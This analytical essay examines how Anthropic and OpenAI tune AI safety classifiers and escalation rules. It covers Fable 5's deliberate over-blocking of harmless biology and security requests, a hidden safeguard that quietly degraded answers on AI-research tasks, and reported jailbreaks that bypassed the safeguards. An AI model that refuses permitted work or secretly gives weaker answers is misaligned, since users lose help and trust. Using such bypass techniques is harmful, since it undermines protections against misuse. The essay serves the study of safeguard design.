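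Cunningham and colleagues simplified this to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. They used this rule for the rebuilt previous design, the exchange classifier, the more compute-intensive classifier in the two-classifier system, and the tests that combined probes with classifiers. They do not state a separate rule for the final system's cutoff. The refusal rate on WildChat only roughly matches the rate on real traffic, where the first three systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%.

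This is the Neyman-Pearson rule with the cap on wrongful refusals, as at Apple. The exception is the classifier that used less compute and screened traffic for the one that used more. The first classifier's cutoff had to flag "the vast majority" of attacks from internal red-teaming, so the team limited misses there instead, but it didn't publish a number.

Neither paper derives its refusal limit from an acceptable amount of harm. Cunningham and colleagues wanted fewer refusals and lower costs because the first system's figures "limited the deployment viability". Cost also affected the choice of design. Another version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents a system with two separate classifiers as the one ready for production. That system refused 0.036% of traffic. The probe-based system refused 0.050%, or about 1,400 more requests in every 10 million, but its safeguards cost an eighth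 as much. It also had a lower measured vulnerability rate, although that rate was based on a single vulnerability.

A refusal limit still implies how many wrongful refusals are worth accepting to prevent one miss. In the earlier bell-curve example, with the same 0.1% rate, that number was about 3,300, which would be very low if a single answer could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that some misses are acceptable because building such a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs reliable answers to many questions. It therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and does not aim to block every isolated fact.

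Sharma and colleagues put rough numbers on this argument. They assumed that an attacker using an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the classifiers, the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and partial detail otherwise, which lowers the average chance per step to 77%. The chance of completing all the steps then falls about eightfold for a 10-step process and, on average, by a factor of about 36,000 for a 50-step process (the paper reports a median of about 100,000). The paper offers this calculation as an illustration, and the cutoffs did not come from it, though a company could use a similar calculation to work out how much protection it needs.

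Anthropic applied its tolerance for harm by judging the finished system. In May 2025, it said it believed that its safeguards as a whole met the "persistent attempts" standard, citing red-teaming among other evidence. When testers later found weaknesses in the previous design, the researchers improved the classifier and kept a tight limit on refusals. That is reasonable if a stricter cutoff would have stopped few additional attacks, but neither paper reports human red-teaming of the same system at several cutoffs, so the benefit of allowing more refusals is unknown. On the published evidence, Anthropic set the cutoff to fit a budget for wrongful refusals and computing, and had no numerical limit on harm that would have required a different cutoff. For Claude Fable 5, later in 2026, Anthropic chose a larger safety margin, accepting more wrongful blocks to be surer of catching harmful requests.

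## Claude Fable 5 in 2026, set to block harmless requests on purpose

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Fable 5 was more capable than any model the company had previously offered to the public, and Anthropic was particularly worried about its skill at biology research and at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, was the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and only a small group of security partners could use it. Anthropic accepted that Fable's safeguards would block many harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner. It changed the safeguards repeatedly over the next five months.

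| Date in 2026 | Change to Fable | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch, with most biology and much cybersecurity work sent to a weaker model | Anthropic's choice |
| June 11 | Anthropic agrees to make a hidden safeguard visible | Public criticism |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends access for everyone | A US export-control order |
| July 1 | Return, with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | The order, and talks with the government |
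| August 7 | Far fewer biology requests blocked | Anthropic's choice |
| September 1 and November 9 | Versions 5.1 and 5.2, which block less | Anthropic's choice, amid customer complaints |

### The launch settings

Fable's classifiers extended the ones Anthropic already used against weapons requests. When they flagged a request, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and notified the user. The cybersecurity classifiers covered offensive work broadly, not just writing attack code. Other classifiers targeted distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers.

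The classifiers were set most broadly for biology. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company was no longer certain that this was enough, because it worried about well-funded attackers and its newest models were better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, whatever their purpose. It later said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

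The company stated its tolerance for misses only in words. It thought it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. Testers in a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

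Anthropic set no public limit on wrongful blocks either. In the developer guide *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write that the safeguards "are tuned first for robustness". This reversed the priorities in Anthropic's two research papers on its weapons classifiers, which put limiting refusals first.

### Why fallback justifies a lower cutoff

The cost rule sets the cutoff at C_block / (C_block + C_miss). For a refusal, C_block is the full value of the lost answer. With a fallback, a harmless user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so C_block is only the difference in value between the two models' answers. If the Opus answer is worth 90% as much, C_block falls to a tenth. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a refusal, the cutoff then falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

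In the earlier bell-curve example, that change raises wrongful blocks from about 22,000 a day to about 90,000 and cuts the number of harmful requests that get through from three to about one. But 90,000 fallbacks burden users only as much as 9,000 refusals would, so users as a group lose less than before.

Fallback also reduces the benefit of a correct block, because someone with a harmful request may get an answer from Opus 4.8 too. The block prevents only the extra damage that Fable's answer would have done. If V is the value of an answer to a harmless user and D the damage from an answer to a harmful one, the system should block when

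p > (V_Fable − V_Opus) / [(V_Fable − V_Opus) + (D_Fable − D_Opus)].

Fallback works best where Opus is nearly as useful as Fable for honest work but far less dangerous. Where the two are equally dangerous, the right-hand side is 1 and blocking achieves nothing. Biology is hard because Fable can be both much more useful and much more dangerous than Opus, since a drug developer may need the same skill as a weapon maker.

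Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, relies on this comparison. The classifiers fired consistently in every cybersecurity test, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that it gave attackers no additional help beyond what Opus gives. The tests did not measure how much help Opus itself gives. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, every successful break in the card's attack tests ran on the fallback model.

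A wrongful fallback can also cause a user more trouble than a slightly worse answer. As Bricken and colleagues explain, developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API have to request the fallback in every call, or they get a refusal. In Claude's apps the switch is automatic, but the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text the user didn't write can cause the switch.

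Anthropic initially didn't charge for requests that the classifiers blocked before any output, and it offered a discount on processing the conversation again with Opus. It now charges for such blocks in biology, distillation and AI development, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It says these categories have its lowest false positive rates, but users whose harmless requests are blocked in them still have to pay.

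### What "under 5% of sessions" counts

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct fallbacks, so it is not a false positive rate, which counts only harmless requests.

The false positive rate per session depends on what "harmless" means. If it means that the user had no bad intent, nearly every fallback was a false positive, because attackers are a tiny share of users, and the rate would have been almost the same as the published figure. If it means that the policy allowed the request, the rate was lower, because Anthropic intended to block most biology and a good deal of honest security work. Anthropic used the first, wider sense in August, when it described its blocks on legitimate biology users as false positives, although it had chosen to block nearly all biology.

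An average can also hide users whose sessions almost always fall back. Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology, chemistry or security, and 90% of those fall back, along with 1% of all other sessions. The average fallback rate would be about 3.7%, which is under 5%, but a biologist would rarely get an answer from Fable.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test in June, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's classifiers blocked 43, or 36%.

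| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The 36% depends on the tester's choice of subjects and isn't an estimate for ordinary use, but the results within each subject are informative even with so few questions. If the classifiers blocked only 80% of high-school biology questions, the chance of them blocking all 15 would have been about 4%. The evidence that they block school biology more often than virology is weaker, since the gap could easily be due to chance.

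The test also shows how a wrongful block could be more disruptive than Anthropic intended. The tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and each block produced an error message and no answer from Opus. In a project that runs several AI agents at once, one such error could stop the whole session.

Security researchers complained about the filters despite the zero for computer security. The French report *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* describes simple tasks such as code analysis setting them off. Both findings are plausible, because exam questions test knowledge and the cybersecurity classifiers targeted practical work.

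Benchmarks average over fields in the same way. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, four points ahead of Opus 4.8. The testers had fallback switched on, so the score reflected any points lost to blocked requests. Fable could therefore be the best public model on average and still be no better than Opus for a biologist.

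### A safeguard that users could not see

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Fable would also identify requests about "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models) and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. This safeguard affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, which would be 3,000 requests a day on a service that handles 10 million.

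The secrecy has a security benefit, because an attacker can learn from each refusal they see. But it also makes a wrongful block much more harmful. A user who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the request, use another model or report the mistake, while a user who sees no notice may accept a bad answer as the model's best work. The company also loses a way to find false positives, because users can't report errors they don't notice. Few requests were affected, but any AI researcher who got a poor answer had reason to wonder whether the hidden limit had caused it.

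Anthropic told WIRED on June 11 that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said it would make the safeguard visible. By December, requests in this category openly fell back to Opus 5, a newer model. The category covered a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and building systems for large-scale training.

Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress, an objection that visibility doesn't address. Anthropic also competes with some of the people whose work it restricts here, so outsiders have more reason to question its motives than they do when it restricts work on biological weapons.

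### The export-control order and the July classifier

On June 12, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

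Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. It concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which Fable's safeguards blocked out of caution.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier, working closely with the government, which lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is recall on a single technique, so it doesn't show what share of all harmful requests the classifier would catch. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more.

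According to paddo, many users believed that Anthropic had returned a less capable model, until an outside benchmark tester found that the model was the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's own evidence makes this change hard to justify by the cost rule. When the classifier blocks the technique, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus has safeguards that stop the request, D_Fable − D_Opus is close to zero for this behaviour, so the block prevents almost no damage. A stricter classifier might still have prevented the technique from developing into something worse. The change also ended a shutdown that had left every user without the model, and that was worth many wrongful blocks. On that reasoning, though, the damage from a miss included the government's likely reaction as well as any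 harm from the answer.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks. It said these promises extended nearly two years of cooperation. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

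### The safety margin and the four categories

Anthropic made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so a request had to look clearly safe to get through. A wide margin also makes jailbreaks less effective. Suppose a request for attack code normally scores 0.9, and rewording it lowers the score to 0.4. The rewording works if the cutoff is 0.5 but fails if the cutoff is 0.2. With a low cutoff, a weak jailbreak unblocks only requests that already looked nearly safe. Anthropic said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 was minor in this way.

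In July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Hacking a system with its owner's permission, developing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't | Block until it can better identify trustworthy users |
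| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, and treat any block as a likely false positive |

Dual-use activities are useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that high-risk dual-use tasks are part of a security professional's daily work. When the model refuses to help a professional with one of these tasks, the refusal is correct under Anthropic's policy, so it wouldn't count towards a false positive rate based on that policy. A company could therefore report a very low false positive rate even if its model were useless to security professionals.

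Anthropic's policy classifies finding vulnerabilities as high-risk or low-risk dual use depending on what other companies' models can do. If a competitor releases a model that can find a certain type of vulnerability, finding that type moves from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, even though Fable is as capable as before.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Amazon's report had led to a shutdown of almost three weeks, and Anthropic argued that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious such a finding was. It proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for merely informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

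An assessor scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could find it. If the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

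A reported weakness's level on the severity scale is supposed to determine Anthropic's response. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple banks or power grids, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also said it was creating a team to watch for reports around the clock.

Because the scale measures gain over existing tools, the same output can score differently at different times. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, the finding would have scored high. The same finding would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

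The finding in the Amazon report would also have scored at or near zero by Anthropic's account, since weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic therefore has an interest in governments adopting this scale. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still sensible, because an attacker gains little from a difficult bypass if an easier tool gives the same result. But the score depends on which tools the assessor counts as widely available. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent an assessor from giving a low score in the first place.

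### Looser settings from August to December

On August 7, Anthropic introduced the rewritten biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork then mostly went to Fable. The company still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and biology interventions would fall by 85%. The biology figure probably describes the August change again, because the system card says Fable 5.1 had the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

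The card reports a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable. It nevertheless reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, because Anthropic had changed the policy and improved the classifier. Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders usually have. It still blocks the same work on compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers.

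Anthropic also took a sample of real cybersecurity sessions and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. This test comes much closer to measuring a false positive rate than the 5% figure does, because every session in it should have gone through.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so comparing their scores gives another measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed commands, because its cybersecurity safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to security.

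Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early tests of Fable 5.2, released on November 9, than with 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two fields accounted for all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity.

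Multiplying the reductions would put biology blocks at about 9% of their launch level and cybersecurity blocks at about 16%. Both figures are rough because the September cybersecurity reduction applied only to some users, and Anthropic may not have measured each change on the same traffic. Blocks can also fall because people take their questions elsewhere. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

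Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. For 5.1, it had published a recall test in which the classifiers caught essentially every harmful example. A test that easy can detect a serious failure but not a small loss of protection.

### Was the margin worth its cost?

Anthropic defends the wide margin by comparing the June launch with a later one. A biologist whose questions all went to Opus 4.8 on June 9 was getting the same model as the day before, while programmers and analysts got Fable weeks or months early. Apart from interruptions and errors, the margin left hardly anyone worse off than a delay would have. Critics compare the launch with what a more precise classifier would have allowed, so they count every blocked harmless question, such as one about giraffes, as a loss.

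The company also argues that a miss in biology could be catastrophic and that dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Its example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug scientists developed after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. This justifies caution about virology and toxicology, but not about school biology, where Fable's answer adds almost nothing to the danger. Anthropic blocked those questions because its classifier could not yet reliably separate them from dangerous ones. The August update supports this reading, because in Anthropic's tests the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Most of the biology fallbacks in June had therefore allowed an earlier launch but added little safety.

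That defence weakens as the weeks become months. In December, Anthropic still told users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and advised against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. Organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedicine can apply to be vetted for access to Mythos instead (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This fits the cost rule, because a request for exploit code is less likely to be harmful if it comes from a known security firm than from an anonymous account. It also means an independent researcher whose work Fable blocks needs Anthropic's approval to use the same model without those blocks.

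## OpenAI's escalation rules, from a flag to a reviewer or the police

Besides refusing a request, OpenAI may have staff review the sender's account, ban it or tell the police, and each step has its own trigger. A wrongful police report can put someone in jail for weeks, which is far worse than being wrongly refused an answer, so a trigger that suits one step may be far too low for a more serious one.

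### Two monitors for biology, then the account

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its users. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety found that it could pull together published research on creating and modifying biological threats, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology.

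OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card sorts biology content into three main groups. "Biological weaponization" covers help with almost no legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders. "High risk dual use" covers practical help with designing, altering or growing a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine. The low-risk group covers general scientific explanations.

Two monitors cover all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picks out exchanges about biology, and a slower reasoning monitor checks whether those exchanges are dangerous. Anthropic also screens for weapons in two stages, but OpenAI's first stage filters by topic rather than harm, so it is supposed to flag even a pupil's question about cells.

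According to VentureBeat, the topic classifier has 96% recall for biology content and the reasoning monitor has 84% recall for weaponization content. If their misses are independent, together they catch about 81% of weaponization requests. OpenAI's threat model assumes that an attacker would have to probe the model for weeks or months, which makes the misses less alarming than if a single answer were enough to build a weapon. Someone who needed 20 separate answers would get about four of them on the first try and set off about 16 flags. This estimate would not hold if the attacker found one wording that gets past both monitors, but they would have to find it before a reviewer closed the account.

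Recall doesn't measure how often a flag is wrong. Suppose that 3% of the 10 million daily requests in the earlier example concern biology, and that all 100 harmful requests are about biological weapons. If the reasoning monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless biology requests, it raises about 300 false alarms and 81 correct flags, so about a fifth of its flags are correct. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100, fewer than 3% are correct. Either rate might be acceptable for stopping an answer, but automatically banning every flagged account would mostly affect innocent users.

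OpenAI combines automated detection with human review of accounts. It bans users who seek weapons content and may report them to the police "in extreme cases". Reviewers have more time than the automated monitors, which have to act before the user reads the answer. A reviewer only has to act before the user can do serious harm with it.

OpenAI has also treated later models as High capability in biology, including gpt-5-thinking in its *GPT-5 System Card* and all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card*. The AI security company NeuralTrust describes the same pair of monitors for GPT-5.6, plus a new layer for the two more capable GPT-5.6 models. In this layer, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If harmful content seems likely, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to resume. A false alarm briefly delays the answer. OpenAI kept these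 safeguards in its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

### The steps for threats of violence

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out how the company handles users who may be planning violence.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Cost of a mistaken step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A request for help that could enable violence | The model | The user loses an answer |
| Human review | An automated flag on a chat or account | Software | A stranger reads private conversations |
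| Ban | A serious enough breach of the rules | Trained reviewers | The user loses the account, but can appeal |
| In-depth investigation | Signs of potentially serious real-world harm | Trained reviewers | Staff look further into an innocent person's life |
| Police referral | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | OpenAI, with outside experts on hard cases | Police may question or arrest an innocent person |

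Reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss a flag as harmless. OpenAI can restore an account after an appeal, but it can't undo the last step, a report to the police.

### The account that OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens more in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account of hers in June 2025, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

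OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge suspect's ChatGPT account, and reviewers considered both banning it and referring it to the police. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police after she had described gun violence over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. Some wanted to, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm pressing OpenAI to disclose what it knew. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that OpenAI contacted Canada's national police only after the attack.

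At the time, OpenAI required an "imminent and credible risk" before referring an account to the police, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26 that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June. She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police.

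O'Leary dates the work with outside experts on these criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have started loosening the standard before the attack. If so, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had banned under the old ones, and might have reported this one in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such check in the letter.

The shooter had also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. A ban without a referral can therefore leave a company knowing less about a dangerous person than before. OpenAI promised to improve that system, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and periodically reassess the cutoffs its software uses to detect potential violence.

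On December 7, OpenAI asked US federal courts to dismiss lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that an American journalist who published some of the chats found that ChatGPT had also taught the shooter to get around its safeguards. Both accounts can be true. Refusals can't stop an attacker who doesn't need the answers, but hundreds of refusals over violence give the company a strong reason to review a user's account.

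### Referrals since then

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say which countries received the referrals or how many led to charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

OpenAI linked to news reports on two cases as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, a Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. That puts his arrest around June 20, so this referral isn't one of the 200. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators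 his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI reports far more people over child sexual abuse material than over violence. It sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US child protection non-profit, in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. That is roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of police referrals for violence, though one user can account for several reports. An abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a referral over violence depends on a prediction. NCMEC also reviews the reports before sending them to the police, as OpenAI explained in its child safety report for early 2025, but referrals over violence have no equivalent of NCMEC.

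### Warnings and pauses

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI announced more steps between a refusal and a ban. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

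The steps for people who look for child abuse material are more explicit. OpenAI announced them on November 16 in OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarises them:

1. A warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and points the user to help.
2. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available.
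3. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions.
4. OpenAI may eventually close the account or report the user to the authorities.

OpenAI already reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) when OpenAI identifies it, so these steps presumably matter most for people who ask for such material without uploading any.

The first penalty is mild enough to justify a fairly low cutoff. A survivor or a child protection worker who sets off the warning by mistake loses a conversation and a day's access, which is much less serious than a police report. The warning may also deter someone who has not yet committed a crime. OpenAI consulted two academics who had independently evaluated a trial of such messages. But a determined offender learns from the warning that OpenAI has noticed, and can go elsewhere. The summary also omits how many violations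 lead to each later step, so a user can't tell whether OpenAI skipped one.

### How a lower trigger multiplies wrongful reports

Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 100 of them are seriously planning an attack in a given year. Reviewers give each account a risk score. As in the earlier examples, planners' scores and everyone else's follow bell curves, this time centered 4.5 standard deviations apart. All these numbers are invented.

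| Trigger for a police report | Planners reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Medium | 59 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Loose | 78 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

Each step down catches 19 more planners. The first step adds 900 wrongful reports, or about 47 for each extra planner caught, and the second adds 9,000, or about 474 for each. Even the loose trigger results in wrongful reports on only 0.01% of innocent users, but there are a million innocent users for every planner.

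OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter come to about 800 a year. O'Leary puts the number of users in the hundreds of millions, so the company reports roughly one to four users per million each year. The strict trigger in the example leads to 1.4 reports per million users and the medium one to more than 10, so OpenAI's rate is closer to the strict trigger's, even after the change in its criteria. Its precision could be much better or worse than 29%, because nobody outside the company knows how well its reviewers tell planners from other users.

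### Should the trigger be lower?

The case for a lower trigger is based on the damage a missed attacker can do. If missing one person planning an attack is as bad as 1,000 wrongful reports, the loose trigger is the best of the three. The police can also check things a chat company can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has made threats before. OpenAI says the police and others have "critical authority, context and real-world reach".

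But a report's value depends on the harm it prevents. Many planners would never have attacked, and the police may lack grounds to act against those who would. If only one report in ten on a real planner prevents an attack, reporting one more planner justifies 100 wrongful reports instead of 1,000. That still justifies the medium trigger, which adds 47 wrongful reports per extra planner, but not the loose one, which adds 474. Much of the disagreement over the trigger therefore depends on what the police can do with a report, which OpenAI could learn by following up on its referrals.

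Opponents of a lower trigger worry about what the police will do to innocent people. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to Edelson. One reply is that the company can contact someone else first. It already alerts parents in some cases, and in April it said it would let adults name a trusted contact. But parental alerts reach only families with linked accounts, and a trusted contact helps only users who have chosen one. Wrongful reports also take up police time, and officers who find that 17 of every 18 reports lead nowhere may stop taking them seriously. A body like NCMEC could screen the reports first, though that would give another organisation users' private chats.

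The privacy objection also applies to people who are never reported to the police. If reviewers read 20 accounts for every one they report, the medium trigger means reading about 21,000 accounts a year. Some people with violent thoughts might stop writing to ChatGPT about them and never see its advice to get help. Supporters of a lower trigger can reply that OpenAI already has people read flagged chats, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* described, so reporting more of those accounts adds little intrusion. This is true only if staff would have reviewed the newly reported accounts anyway. If OpenAI also lowers the cutoff for automated flags, reviewers will read many more innocent conversations.

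The Brazilian lawyer's complaint is easier to answer, because OpenAI could send investigators both sides of the conversation. A sentence that looks like a plan may read differently if ChatGPT suggested it or if the user and ChatGPT were writing a story. Sending both sides would disclose more about the user, but a person facing arrest is probably better off if investigators see the context.

### Can anyone check "imminent and credible"?

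OpenAI used nearly the same words for its standard before and after Tumbler Ridge, yet the June 2025 account didn't meet the old standard and would meet the new one. What triggers escalation therefore depends on the detailed criteria behind the wording. OpenAI mentions "structured criteria" for assessing risk but doesn't list them.

The company has also described the test in different ways. Gizmodo reported a test of "imminent threat", the letter to the minister refers to planning, and the April post refers to risk. A person can pose a risk without having a plan. "Credible" could mean either that the user is sincere or that the user is able to carry out the attack.

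"Imminent" is harder still to apply to this case. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so if the word means within days or weeks, OpenAI may have applied its standard correctly in June. The standard would then be at fault, and more careful reviewers would have made the same decision. A company that wants to catch attackers months ahead needs to use a different word or state how far ahead the standard applies.

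OpenAI could test whether its reviewers apply the criteria consistently by giving two of them the same 200 past cases to judge separately. Suppose each would refer ten, and they agree on four of those. They agree on 188 of the 200 cases, or 94%, which sounds good. But two people who each picked ten cases at random would agree on 90.5% on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

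κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Of the 16 cases that at least one reviewer would refer, 12 would depend on who happened to read them. The debate among a dozen employees in 2025 suggests that hard cases do divide OpenAI's staff.

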